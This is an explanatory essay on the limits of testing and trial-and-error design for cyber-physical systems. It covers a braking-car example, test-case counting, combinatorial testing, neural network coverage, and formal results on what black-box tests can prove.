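# Can testing alone predict how cyber-physical systems behave? The limits of tests and of trial-and-error design

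## What are cyber-physical systems, and what is design by trial and error?

In a cyber-physical system, software senses and controls a physical process, usually in a feedback loop. *Verifying learning-enabled cyberphysical systems* (Mitra, 2025) gives delivery drones, self-driving cars, smart electricity grids and insulin pumps as examples. *Design Automation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Seshia, Hu and colleagues, 2017) defines these systems as ones whose behaviour depends on their computational and physical parts together. Reading every line of the program is therefore not enough for an engineer to know what the machine will do.

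The usual way to find out how a cyber-physical system will behave is to run it and watch. Manufacturers have long judged new products by physical testing, but according to *Modeling Basic Aspects of Cyber-Physical Systems, Part II* (2014), carmakers were already worried about how much testing an autonomous vehicle would need. Some computer scientists go further and argue that testing alone cannot predict how these systems will behave, and that building them by testing, repairing and testing again is therefore inadequate.

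### A car that has to brake

A car whose only automatic function is to stop before an obstacle is a cyber-physical system. It has the three parts that Colorado State University's *Foundations of Formal Methods and Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) lists for any such system: sensors, control software and physical hardware that the software commands. A radar measures the distance *d* to the obstacle, and a wheel sensor measures the speed *v*. Many times a second, the control program, or controller, reads both and computes *v*²/2*d*, the constant deceleration needed to stop the car in exactly the remaining distance. When that figure reaches 5 metres per second squared, the controller applies the brakes fully and holds them until the wheel sensor reads zero. The system forms a feedback loop because braking changes the speed, the sensors register the change, and the controller's next command depends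 on the new reading.

When the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), the controller brakes 40 metres from the obstacle. If the tyres can slow the car by 8 metres per second squared on dry tarmac, it stops in 25 metres, 15 metres short of the obstacle. If they can manage only 4 metres per second squared in the wet, the car needs 50 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at about 32 kilometres per hour, even though the same program ran without an error in both cases.

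Something similar happened to a real vehicle in the 2007 Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless vehicles run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Zheng, Julien and colleagues report in *Perceptions on the State of the Art in Verification and Validation* that a bug went undetected through more than 300 miles of test driving, then caused a near collision. To protect the steering system, the interface to the hardware limited how fast the wheels could turn. When the planning software planned a sharp turn at higher speed, the vehicle could not follow it, although the limit and the planned turn might each have looked correct on their own.

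A *behaviour* is one complete course of inputs, internal states and outputs over time, so the braking car's dry stop is one behaviour and its wet collision is another. A *test* is one run of the system, or of a simulation of it, under chosen or recorded conditions, with a verdict at the end. The *oracle* is whatever supplies that verdict. A contact switch on the bumper might be enough for the car, but not if the obstacle is a drifting plastic bag, because an emergency stop is then the wrong outcome and the switch can't detect it.

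*Coverage* measures how much of a system, or of the situations it may encounter, a set of tests has exercised. Mitra describes a strict version used in aviation, statement coverage, in connection with DO-178C, the main document American and European regulators use to approve aerospace software. Statement coverage requires tests to execute every statement in the source code. Two dry-road runs, one with an obstacle and one without, could do this for the braking program without ever putting the car on a wet road. Whether that omission matters depends on the *operational design domain*, the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the makers intend a driving system to work. If they exclude rain, the collision lies outside the domain, and someone has to make sure the car isn't driven in the rain.

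A *model* is a description from which an engineer can work out a system's behaviours without running it. The stopping distance *v*²/2*a*, where *a* is the deceleration that the tyres allow, is a simple example. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that every behaviour of a model satisfies a stated property. For this model, the proof is short. The controller brakes when *v*²/2*d* equals 5, which is at a distance of *v*²/10. If *a* is at least 5, the stopping distance is at most *v*²/10, so the car stops in time at every speed, including those nobody tested. This result holds only for the model, in which the obstacle is stationary and seen early enough, the sensors are accurate, the brakes act at once and there is no ice.

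### Three predictions

Engineers mean at least three things by predicting how such a car will behave, and much of the disagreement about testing comes from confusing them.

A designer may want to know what the car will do in a given situation, such as travelling at 20 metres per second on wet tarmac with a stopped lorry ahead. A test of that situation is good evidence if the situation can be repeated closely enough. She may instead want to know whether the car can ever do a given harmful thing, such as hit a stationary obstacle within its operational design domain. One collision shows that it can, but saying that it can't is a claim about every possible behaviour, and any set of tests covers only a sample of them. Or she may want the *failure rate*, the expected number of failures per hour or per mile under stated conditions of use. This depends on weather and traffic as much as on the car,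 and the wet-road flaw would rarely appear in a desert.

We can know how a system behaves in a particular situation without knowing how often it fails. A car may be known to behave lethally in one situation and still have a very low failure rate, because that situation almost never arises. Similarly, a proof that the car never hits a stationary obstacle doesn't establish how often it hits a moving one.

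In *Logic and Computation*, an introductory lecture at Northeastern University, Stavros Tripakis (2019) asks what programmers can predict about their programs, including whether a program will never crash or will crash only in some cases, and under exactly which conditions. He does not ask how often it will crash. This omission matters when he turns to self-driving cars, because people who compare them with human drivers are usually asking for a rate.

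### The case against trial and error

Tripakis, a specialist in formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems), has argued against trial-and-error design in several papers and lectures, most fully in *Data-Driven and Model-Based Design* (2018). He describes trial-and-error design as a loop in which a team builds a prototype, tests it, fixes the bugs it finds, and repeats, hoping to find fewer bugs each round. The team stops when it finds no more bugs, when the deadline arrives, or for some other technical or commercial reason. A team that tests the braking car only on a dry track could improve the car over many rounds, stop because it finds no more bugs, and still leave the wet-road flaw in place.

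Zheng and colleagues asked researchers in the field whether they agreed that the state of the art consists of repeatedly rerunning a system in live deployment, observing it, and adjusting the hardware and software until it meets its requirements. Of those who answered, 91.3% agreed or strongly agreed. Only 25 of the 82 invited researchers took part, and fewer than half of those called themselves developers, so the percentage itself deserves little weight. Still, it would be odd for specialists to agree so widely with an unflattering account of their own field if it were greatly exaggerated.

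Tripakis makes two objections to this loop. The first is that it does not scale, because as software grows more complex, the number of tests needed for even rudimentary coverage becomes astronomical. He had made the point more carefully a year earlier in *The Science of Software and System Design* (Tripakis, 2017), writing that trial and error "may be feasible for relatively simple systems" but becomes infeasible for complex ones. By complex he meant hard to understand, reason about and defend as correct. Programs that run to millions of lines contribute to this complexity, as do subtle interactions between software and the physical world.

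Even a short program's behaviour can be hard to predict from its text. In another lecture course, *System Specification, Verification, and Synthesis*, Tripakis (2019) shows a program of a few lines that takes a whole number greater than 1, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 31, the number climbs as high as 9,232 before it comes down. Nobody has proved that the program stops for every starting number. The example is a poor argument for proof over testing, though, because neither has so far settled the question.

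Tripakis also argues that trial and error is unsafe when the system works close to people. Faults may remain in the finished product, and the process itself can do harm, because a team that learns from errors in the field has to let them happen there. He cites the development of self-driving cars "and related accidents", but gives no figures. In his lectures, he also cites the two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max 8, which killed 346 people within five months. He blames the aircraft's control system rather than the pilots, but he also blames dubious business and certification practices, so the crashes cannot show how much of the fault lay with reliance on tests.

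Physical testing is also expensive, according to *Modeling Basic Aspects of Cyber-Physical Systems, Part II*, because it finds flaws only at the end of development, once physical prototypes exist.

### Models, and then models with data

Tripakis contrasts the trial-and-error loop with model-based design, in which engineers build and analyse a model before, or alongside, the real system. A model of a self-driving car cannot cause casualties, is cheaper to build and repair than a prototype, and can be simulated in many copies at once. His argument rests mainly on another advantage, which is that engineers can formally verify a model. Formal verification can show that bugs are absent, whereas testing a prototype can only show that they are present. Simulation alone cannot show that bugs are absent, and his conclusion groups it with testing as a trial-and-error method that gives weaker predictions.

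Model-based design raises the questions of how to turn a model into a working system and where the models come from. Tripakis regards the first as more or less solved, mostly by programs that generate the control code from the model automatically. He regards the second as not adequately addressed. Engineers can write the model of the braking controller because they are designing it, but they also need an *environment model*, a description of the world in which the controller will work, including wet tarmac, worn tyres and unpredictable pedestrians. Tripakis calls building good environment models an art, and he reports that companies value theirs, such as the car industry's engine models, more highly than the controllers themselves.

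Model-based design has succeeded largely in predictable environments. In *Self-Improving Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jha credits it with great success on assembly-line robots and chemical plants, which operate under heavy constraints and seldom encounter the unexpected. City streets are less predictable, and for such settings engineers have come to rely on systems that learn from large amounts of data.

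In 2018 Tripakis proposed "data-driven and model-based design", in which engineers learn models from data and keep the mathematical checks. They could take measurements to set the numbers in a model of the brakes, and observe people to model how a human operator acts. He also proposed using data to build the system itself. Given a set of examples *E* and a specification φ, engineers would construct a system that agrees with every example and provably satisfies φ. For the braking car, *E* might be recordings of good drivers coming to a stop, and φ the requirement never to touch a stationary obstacle. In ordinary machine learning, engineers look for a controller that fits the recordings and "generalizes well", but "well" is often hard to define. Under Tripakis's proposal, a controller generalizes well if it fits the recordings and meets φ.

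Tripakis's evidence comes from protocols that computers use to exchange messages. Adding example scenarios turned a protocol design problem that no algorithm can solve in general into one that his group could solve in several interesting cases. Those protocols don't involve anything like the pedestrians a self-driving car encounters. He also acknowledged that existing formal methods might fall short, in the near term, for components that learn, such as the car's image recognition. He has continued to work on the problem, including in a 2024 paper with Yuhao Zhou on verifying systems controlled by neural networks.

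### What the argument does not claim

Testing is still useful. Tripakis tells his students that it is "fundamental", a discipline in its own right and the method industrial software engineering relies on most, but he does not think it is enough. His central claim is that models and proofs permit stronger predictions than testing does. That claim would hold even if testing turned out to predict a good deal.

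Trial and error can still be a reasonable way to design. Sifakis (2014) writes that engineers developed incremental prototyping and testing to deal with uncertain requirements, and that they do some of it with proper experimental design and hypothesis testing and some by rules of thumb. For small parts, trial and error can be the better method. An engineer writing in the trade magazine Design World recalls components so small and relatively simple that his team could build and destroy many samples for less time and money than a meaningful simulation would have taken. He adds that a simulation needs experiments to validate it anyway. According to *Software Abstractions and Human Cyber Physical Systems Architecture Modelling*, the software industry has built larger and in many ways better systems mostly by trial and error, but with high costs, frequent delays and cancellations, and poor dependability.

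Specialists do not trust models alone either. All but one of the respondents to Zheng and colleagues said that simulation alone is not enough, and one of them remarked that "no one ever found oil by drilling through a map on a table". Course slides from New York University repeat the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about some of his own code, which he had proved correct but not tried.

The argument still depends on premises that Tripakis mostly states in a sentence or two each, and any of them could be wrong, or right for only some of the three predictions. The claim that adequate coverage takes an astronomical number of tests depends on what counts as a different case, and 19.9 and 20 metres per second may not need separate tests. If the car behaves much the same between two tested speeds, a few tests can stand in for many others, unless the program contains a hidden threshold.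 It might be possible to measure a failure rate even where adequate coverage is infeasible, because a rate needs only a fair sample of driving, though perhaps a very large one. Repeated repair may make a car steadily safer, or each repair may introduce new faults. The preference for models assumes that somebody can write down, or learn from data, a good enough description of roads and the people on them.

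## How many behaviours would exhaustive testing have to cover?

We can count cases to check Tripakis's claim that adequate coverage takes an astronomical number of tests. The easiest case to count is software that takes some inputs, returns an output and stores nothing between runs, such as a routine that adds two 32-bit whole numbers. Each number has 2³² possible values, about 4.3 billion, so together they make 2⁶⁴ combinations, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Tretmans calculates in *Testing Challenges for Cyber Physical Systems* that trying them all at a billion tests a second would take 585 years.

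With only one 32-bit input, the same tester would finish in about four seconds. People do test such functions exhaustively, which shows whether a function can ever go wrong. Mikaitis, Giordano and Rizyal (2025), in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Julia*, ran functions such as the logarithm on every finite 32-bit number, so they could state each function's worst error. For 64-bit numbers they could state only the worst error they had found. Such checks also catch faults in widely used software. *RLIBM-32* (2021) reports that several mainstream mathematics libraries, including Intel's, return wrongly rounded results for some 32-bit inputs.

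### Memory, order and continuous time

The braking controller is harder to test because it stores whether it is already braking. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 21 metres from the obstacle. The controller keeps the brakes on if the car began braking from 20 metres per second, but leaves them off if the car has been cruising at 10. The speed and distance readings are the same in both cases, so a tester who doesn't know what the controller stores has to try sequences of readings rather than single readings.

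Suppose the sensors are coarse and report only 100 distances and 50 speeds. That makes 5,000 pairs of readings, so 5,000 tests would cover every case for a controller without memory. But a controller with memory can respond to the sequence of readings, and at ten readings a second, one second of driving has 5,000¹⁰ possible sequences, about 10³⁷. Most of these are physically impossible, since a car can't jump from 90 metres away to 10 between readings. But even if only three readings could follow any given one, ten seconds of driving would have nearly 10⁵¹ sequences.

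Sifakis (2023), in *Testing System Intelligence*, likewise states that exhaustive *black-box testing*, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs, is possible only for memoryless functions on finite domains, such as simple logic circuits. Someone who has read the braking program knows that it remembers a single yes-or-no fact, and could cover both possibilities with 10,000 tests. A black-box tester doesn't have this knowledge, so can't limit the number of tests in this way.

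Running programs at the same time multiplies the number of behaviours again, because their steps can interleave in different orders. Two programs of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three in about 5.6 trillion. Most of these orders make no difference, but a few can be disastrous. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) mentions the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, on which a complex series of events let a low-priority task hold up a more urgent one until critical processes locked.

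A pedestrian can step off the kerb at any moment and at any point, so no finite list of tests covers every case. Engineers make the list finite by choosing a grid, such as one test for every metre per second of speed, and judging that nothing important happens between the grid points. An autonomous system has to be tested over combinations of inputs, stored state and environment, so Tretmans calls testing everything before release an illusion and wants quality control to continue after release.

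### A driving example

Suppose engineers want to test an automated driving system in simulation, on one stretch of road with one vehicle ahead. They use five parameters for the car and its surroundings (speed, tyre grip, rainfall, light and the curvature of the road) and five for the other vehicle (distance, position in the lane, speed, the moment it brakes and how hard). If each parameter can take twenty values, there are 20¹⁰ scenarios, about 10¹³. Running them all on 10,000 machines, at one second each, would take 32 years. Adding a second vehicle with its own five parameters multiplies the number of scenarios by 20⁵, or 3.2 million, and raises the time to about 100 million years.

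All of this happens on a single road layout. Sifakis (2026) points out in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that testers have to cover different layouts (roundabouts, motorway slip roads, junctions with stop signs or lights) and the different things that moving traffic can do on each.

Bar-Yam (2013), in *The Limits of Phenomenology*, put this growth into a general formula. He imagined observers who record a system's response to every possible condition in a table, without looking inside the system. If it takes *I*<sub>C</sub> bits to specify a condition and *I*<sub>A</sub> bits to specify a response, the complete table has 2^*I*<sub>C</sub> rows and contains *I*<sub>A</sub> × 2^*I*<sub>C</sub> bits. Each extra bit of input therefore doubles the number of tests, while an extra bit of output adds only one bit to each row. The ten driving parameters amount to about 43 bits, and the second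 vehicle adds nearly 22 more, which multiplies the number of tests by millions.

Bar-Yam applied the formula to computer chips. It implies that nobody could adequately test a chip with more than 200 bits of input. He pointed to the faulty Intel processors of the 1990s, which passed extensive testing and fitted a socket with 273 pins (though some only supply power). Chip designers coped by dividing chips into modules that engineers could test separately. Two modules with 20 on-off inputs each need about 2 million tests in total, whereas a single block with 40 needs about a trillion. But Bar-Yam cautioned that many systems don't divide so easily. For example, separate tests might well have missed the steering fault in the Urban Challenge vehicle.

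The formula gives the number of tests needed when any condition could produce any response, but Bar-Yam showed that real systems are more constrained. A table of one person's responses to every possible sentence of about 200 letters would take more than 10⁶⁰ bits, yet by his estimate a complete physical description of the person would take only about 10³¹ bits. The responses must therefore be related to one another, and a much shorter description must exist. He concluded that nobody predicts from observations alone, and that people who believe they do are relying on a simple model, such as the assumption that some factor makes no difference or that intermediate conditions have intermediate outcomes.

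### Which cases can testers leave out?

The main reply to the counting argument, which Bar-Yam's conclusion does not rule out, is that most cases are redundant. When the braking controller is not yet braking, it does one of two things, depending on whether *v*²/2*d* has reached 5. Its 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of 32-bit readings therefore fall into two *equivalence classes*, sets of cases that a tester treats as interchangeable. A careful tester might run about ten cases, one from the middle of each class and the rest close to the boundary.

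This reduction assumes that if the system handles one member of a class correctly, it handles all of them correctly. Sifakis defines two test cases as equivalent for a given requirement if their runs receive the same verdict. The tester doesn't know those verdicts in advance, so she has to derive the classes from the specification or the program, and she may get them wrong. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after a numerical conversion failed. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the only condition needed to trigger the failure was a horizontal velocity higher than that of the earlier Ariane 4. A tester who had put all flight velocities into one class would have thought a test at an Ariane 4 velocity was enough.

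Code coverage makes the number of tests depend on the size of the program instead of the number of inputs. Besides statement coverage, engineers use *branch coverage*, which requires every decision in the program to go each way at least once. Engineers who rely on coverage assume that faulty code will fail when a test executes it, whatever the input. The American warship USS Yorktown was disabled when someone entered a zero in a database field and the software tried to divide by it. A test with any other number would have executed the same division and passed.

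*Combinatorial testing* relies on the idea that a fault seldom needs many conditions to coincide. Kuhn (2012), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, gives the example of a failure that occurred only when an altitude setting was 0 metres and a flow rate was below 2.2 litres per minute. Any set of tests that includes every pair of values will include that pair. Such a set can be small because each test covers many pairs. In the driving example, each scenario has ten parameters and so covers 45 pairs of values. Covering all 18,000 pairs therefore takes at least 400 tests. By the same reasoning, covering every triple of values takes at least 20³ tests, every set of four at least 20⁴, and so on.

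| What the tests must include | Minimum number of tests | Time on 10,000 machines at one second each |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 400 | 1 second |
| Every set of four values | 160,000 | 16 seconds |
| Every set of six values | 64 million | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| Every full combination | about 10¹³ | 32 years |

Real test sets are often two or three times larger than these minimums because some pairs appear more than once. They grow little as parameters are added, though. According to NIST, the American standards institute where Kuhn works, the number of tests is proportional to *v*ᵗ log *n*, where *n* is the number of parameters, *v* the number of values each can take, and *t* the number of values to be combined. By that formula, adding the second vehicle, which multiplied the exhaustive count by 3.2 million, increases the number of combinatorial tests by about 18%.

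### How many conditions does a fault need?

The saving depends on no fault needing more than *t* conditions at once to trigger it. Kuhn and his colleagues studied records of real failures for evidence of this. Of 342 American recalls of software-controlled medical devices, 109 had enough detail to show what triggered the failure. Testing every pair of settings would have exposed 97% of those flaws, and the most complex needed four conditions. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of documented failures, and none needed more than six. In *Our Research Program*, Kuhn has since reported the same maximum of six across thousands of failure reports. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore describes tests of every four-way to six-way combination as "effectively exhaustive", but adds that they don't guarantee finding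 every defect.

These records contain only failures that somebody noticed and diagnosed. A fault that needs ten conditions to coincide would rarely cause a failure, and when it did, the report might well be among the 233 recalls with too little detail to use. If the records were missing many complex faults for these reasons, we would expect products already on the market, whose easy faults have presumably been removed, to fail in more complicated ways than products still in development. Kuhn and colleagues found instead that the medical devices, which were already on the market, failed in simpler ways than the systems under development. This is moderately good evidence that the ceiling is real for ordinary software, although Kuhn calls an early group of six studies "certainly not conclusive" in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*.

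The evidence is weaker for machines that act in the world. The nearest case in the 2004 paper is the planning software that operated NASA's Deep Space 1 probe without human intervention. Testing all pairs found over 80% of some classes of bug in the planner, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well for real-time software and for anything that depends on the order of events, and most cyber-physical systems fit that description. Hard-to-locate bugs also tend to involve more factors. Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues (2016) conclude that combinatorial tests should still find them if the indirect factors are present during testing.

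That proviso matters even for simple faults. The wet-road flaw in the braking car needs only one condition, tyres that cannot slow the car at 5 metres per second squared. If tyre grip is on the list of parameters, the 400 tests will include that condition, and even twenty tests would. But if nobody thought to list tyre grip, testing every combination of the other nine parameters on a dry track would never reveal the flaw. As a partial check on the list, NIST suggests looking for branches of the program that a combinatorial test set leaves unexecuted, since these probably mean that the testers described the inputs badly. The check cannot help with the braking program, which has no branch for wet roads.

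Developers of driving systems already use these methods. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) calls combinatorial testing a cornerstone of scenario generation. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes covering all combinations of two or three influential factors, fewer than the four to six that NIST recommends for strong assurance.

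### Neural networks and open roads

Code coverage is informative because programmers write different pieces of code for different tasks. A typical neural network for recognising images passes every picture through the same arithmetic, so one photograph of an empty road can execute nearly all of the code. The network stores what it has learned in numerical parameters, and nobody knows what most of them mean individually. Researchers have instead tried measures such as *neuron coverage*, which counts the units a test activates, much as statement coverage counts the lines it executes. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, accepts that such measures can point to systematic errors, but argues that they don't address whether the network's answers are valid.

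Equivalence classes also work poorly for neural networks. A change to a picture that is too small for a person to see can change the network's classification. In a well-known case, a network misclassified a slightly altered picture of a panda as a gibbon. The original and altered pictures belong to the same class by any standard the oracle could apply, but one passes and the other fails. Sifakis thinks testers might still be able to use such classes if they could find statistical criteria for what causes these errors. It is therefore much harder to tell how far a pass extends to neighbouring cases for a network than for the braking controller.

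On open roads, it is hard to decide what full coverage would mean. Sheikhi and Bak (2023) consider branch and line coverage inadequate for cyber-physical systems, so *Coverage Explorer* measures how widely the tests spread over the system's possible states. A state unlike any seen before adds about one point, while a near-duplicate adds less. For a quantity that ranges from 0 to 100, states at 20 and 60 score about 2, and a third at 25 raises the score only to about 2.6. But the user has to choose which quantities to measure, their limits, and how close two states must be to count as similar. *WM-Cov* (2026) sorts driving tests into categories of road conditions, interactions, risks and behaviour, and calculates the share of categories, and of pairs of categories, that the tests have reached. Tests score 100% if they reach everything on the designers' list, even if the list omits a hazard.

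Even testing every item on a good list would not give a failure rate. Wiesbrock gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% if those numbers are reversed. The true figure is 90.7% for cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany. A set of tests chosen to cover every pair of driving conditions is unrepresentative in the same way, because it may give a downpour as much weight as a dry afternoon. Wiesbrock proposes attaching probabilities to the conditions in the operational design domain and drawing test cases in proportion to them, which requires engineers to know how often each condition occurs as well as which conditions are possible.

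## What does a passed test tell us about cases that were not tested?

However testers choose their cases, they leave most possible cases untested and assume that the system will behave in those as it did in the ones they ran. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the best-known warning against this assumption in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), where he wrote that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...".

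Dijkstra offered the remark, which people usually quote alone, as the corollary of an argument about a multiplication circuit. His university had installed a computer that could multiply two 27-bit whole numbers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of those multiplications in its working life, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so it had to get all of them right. Testers who sampled the pairs might miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that nobody could convincingly demonstrate the circuit's correctness from its inputs and outputs alone, and that engineers had to take its internal structure into account.

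*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out two exceptions to the claim in its title. A tester can try every input if there are few enough, and even when there are infinitely many, a passed test rules out a bug for the input tested. Both exceptions assume that the system will respond to the same input in the same way next time.

### What tests can refute and what they can prove

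In *A Theory of Black-Box Tests*, Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020) worked out which requirements a black-box tester can settle. They distinguish prohibitions from obligations. A system that satisfies a *prohibition* will still satisfy it if some of the system's possible behaviors are removed, while a system that satisfies an *obligation* will still satisfy it if behaviors are added.

Their example of a prohibition is that a program may output only lists in ascending order. One list out of order refutes the claim that the program obeys this rule, but a million ordered lists don't prove it, because the program might still produce a disordered one. Their example of an obligation is that a Magic 8-Ball, a fortune-telling toy, must be able to answer "ask again later". Seeing that answer once proves that the toy can give it, but no number of other answers proves that it can't.

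The proof uses an imaginary system, called chaos, that can do anything, so it could have produced whatever a tester observes. Chaos breaks every prohibition and satisfies every obligation, apart from trivial requirements that all systems satisfy or none do. The tester therefore can't rule out that the system being tested breaks a given prohibition, or that it meets a given obligation.

No set of passed tests can prove that a car never hits a stationary obstacle, because that claim is a prohibition. Most claims that a machine can't do a given harmful thing are also prohibitions. The claim that the car can stop from 20 metres per second within 40 metres is an obligation, so one successful stop proves it.

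This result is stronger than Dijkstra's, which relied on there being too many inputs to try. Torabi Dashti and Basin's result holds even if the tester could run infinitely many tests, because a system might respond differently to the same input another time. Strictly, even someone who has tried all 4.3 billion inputs of a 32-bit function has to assume that the function is *deterministic*, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. Black-box tests can't confirm this, because "never give two different outputs for one input" is itself a prohibition.

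People assume without noticing that some machines behave the same way every time. A customer who puts a coin in a coffee machine and gets nothing concludes that it is broken. He sees much the same thing when a slot machine takes his coin and pays nothing, but he can't conclude that it never pays, because he doesn't expect it to behave the same way every time.

Some prohibitions can be violated without any finite test revealing it. Suppose the car must always release its brakes eventually after a stop. If the brakes are still on after an hour, they may yet come off, so no finite test can refute the claim that the car complies. If the car must release them within five seconds, a test can refute that claim. Torabi Dashti and Basin show that, among requirements on how events unfold over time, finite tests can refute exactly the *safety properties*, those where any violation becomes irreparable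 after some finite time.

All these results are about what tests can establish with certainty. Torabi Dashti and Basin set aside tests that give probabilities, such as running a system many times to estimate its failure rate. A passed test can still be good evidence about untested cases, even if it doesn't prove anything about them.

### Interpolating between two tests

A passed test supports an inductive inference from what the system did to what it would do in untested cases. Predictions about physical machines can hardly avoid such inferences. In *Informal Control Code Logic*, Bergstra (2010) finds it almost inconceivable that anyone could predict how a physical device will behave by formal reasoning alone, without combining it with experimental data.

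How much we can infer by induction depends on what we already know. Torabi Dashti and Basin mention that three points on a curve, unless they lie in a straight line, can't refute the claim that the curve is a circle, because some circle passes through them. For the same reason, they can't show that it is a circle. But if we already know that it is a circle, the three points determine the rest of it.

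Within its normal range, a steel beam sags in proportion to the load, so an engineer can predict its sag under loads she has not tested. If the beam sags 4 millimetres under a load of 10 kilonewtons and 8 millimetres under 20, she expects it to sag about 6 millimetres under 15. She could still make a useful prediction if she knew only that each extra kilonewton changes the sag by at most 0.5 millimetres. The first test would then imply a sag of no more than 6.5 millimetres at 15 kilonewtons, and the second a sag of no less than 5.5.

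She also knows that a beam that holds 20 kilonewtons will hold 15. Researchers have had to investigate by experiment whether driving software that passes hard tests will also pass easier ones. Her two tests would not help her predict how the beam behaves at 60 kilonewtons, where the steel might bend permanently.

*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) argues that engineers cannot interpolate between test results in this way for software. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on military aircraft software, had just resigned from a computing panel for the American missile-defence programme known as Star Wars. He wrote the essays to explain why nobody would be able to trust the programme's software. He argued that a system described by continuous functions can contain "no hidden surprises", because small changes in its inputs always cause small changes in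 its outputs. As the blog Wordyard (2007) explains, if we know the values at two points, we know something about the values between them. The functions that describe software are not continuous, so changing one input by one unit can change the output completely.

Parnas accepted that engineers had long built reliable machines with discontinuous behaviour. Before computers, such machines had few enough states for engineers to test every one. Computer hardware has vastly more states, but manufacturers build much of it from many copies of small circuits, each of which they can test exhaustively. Software also has an enormous number of states, but little of this repetition.

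To interpolate safely between tests, an engineer needs a known limit on how fast the output can change. Continuity alone is not enough, because a continuous curve could pass through both of the beam measurements and still have a tall spike between them. Physics rules out the spike by limiting the change in the beam's sag to at most 0.5 millimetres per kilonewton. Ordinary programs and neural networks come with no comparable limit. A typical image-recognition network, for example, computes a continuous function of the picture until the last step, where it picks a label, yet an invisible change to the picture can switch the label from "panda" to "gibbon".

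Under Parnas's argument, engineers can still interpolate between tests of simple cyber-physical systems. He described *hybrid systems*, which behave continuously within each of a few operating states and jump between them. Engineers can list the states and apply ordinary mathematics within each. The braking car has two states, braking and not braking, so an engineer who has read its program can interpolate within each. She cannot do this when the software has more states than anyone can list, or a state that nobody knows about.

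### A fault at a single speed

Suppose the car's wheel sensor reports speeds from 0.1 to 40 metres per second in steps of 0.1. While testing the electronics on a bench, a programmer used 17.3 as the code for "sensor unplugged", then forgot to remove the line that makes the controller ignore that reading. On a dry road, the car stops about 11 metres short of the obstacle from either 17.2 or 17.4 metres per second. At a steady 17.3, the controller ignores every reading and the car hits the obstacle without braking.

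Passes at neighbouring speeds do not help find this fault, however close those speeds are. A tester who tried 100 of the 400 possible speeds, chosen at random, would have a one in four chance of including the one where the fault occurs.

Anyone who read the program would find the line quickly, and tests with full branch coverage would have to include a reading of 17.3. Dijkstra's advice to look at the structure works well here. But a fault at a single value doesn't always have a separate line of code. If a formula in the program divided by the speed minus 17.3, the same line would work at 399 speeds and fail at one, much as a single zero disabled the USS Yorktown.

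The car's physical behaviour can also hide the fault. If its speed wavers and the next reading is 17.4, the controller brakes a fraction of a second late, but the car still stops in time because it has 11 metres to spare. A tester might therefore drive at 17.3 several times, see every test pass, and stop testing that speed.

### Which assumptions would let us generalise?

To draw a firm conclusion about untested cases, an engineer has to make an assumption about the system. Torabi Dashti and Basin formalize this reasoning. Let *C* be the set of systems that could have produced the observed results, *A* the set that fit the assumption, and *R* the set that meet the requirement. Given the assumption, the tests prove the requirement if every system in both *C* and *A* is also in *R*. Without an assumption, *C* always includes chaos, so the tests never prove that a system obeys a prohibition.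 A stronger assumption leaves fewer systems in *A*, so the engineer needs fewer tests to exclude those that violate the requirement.

Equivalence classes rely on the assumption of *uniformity*, which is that one member of a class can represent all the others. The braking program has two classes, one where it should brake and one where it shouldn't, so under this assumption two passed tests would be enough to conclude that the program is correct. That conclusion would be false for the program with the forgotten line.

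*Regularity* is the assumption that if a system handles every case up to a certain size, it will also handle larger ones. Groce (2024), in *(Programs), Proofs and Refutations (and Tests and Mutants)*, imagines students discussing a program that finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part still to search. Their lecturer's first version had a mistake that might rarely show on a long list. One student notices that the mistake always shows when the list has a single entry and that entry is the target. Another suggests testing very small cases thoroughly.

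It is a good suggestion, but the corrected program also shows where regularity can fail. The program adds two list positions and halves the sum. In a list of more than about 1.07 billion entries, that sum can exceed the largest number an ordinary 32-bit integer can hold. The program could pass on every list of up to a thousand entries and still fail on one that long. An engineer also assumes regularity when expecting a car that copes with three pedestrians to cope with thirty.

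Determinism is easier to justify for a program than for a car. A car braking from the same speed and distance may stop in time one day and crash the next because the road is wet. The car looks nondeterministic to a tester who records only speed and distance. Torabi Dashti and Basin think the success of everyday testing indicates that determinism is usually a fair assumption. They exclude systems that run several processes at once, systems that deal with people, and hardware prone to random failure, all of which are common in self-driving cars.

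For systems like these, testers sometimes assume instead that repeating a test *n* times will show them everything the system can do in that case. That is reasonable if the possible behaviors are about equally likely. But if one of them occurs only once in a million runs, *n* has to be in the millions.

Tests can refute these assumptions but can't establish them. Torabi Dashti and Basin therefore recommend that testers either justify determinism by other means, such as analysing the source code, or report the assumption along with their results.

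### Do passes predict passes nearby?

Many practitioners think this understates what they learn from testing. The software developer Ron Jeffries calls Dijkstra's remark "formally correct, and completely misleading" because, he argues, no method gives certainty, not even proof. He is right about certainty, but a proof leaves an engineer to ask whether the model matches the machine, while testing leaves her in doubt about every case she didn't run.

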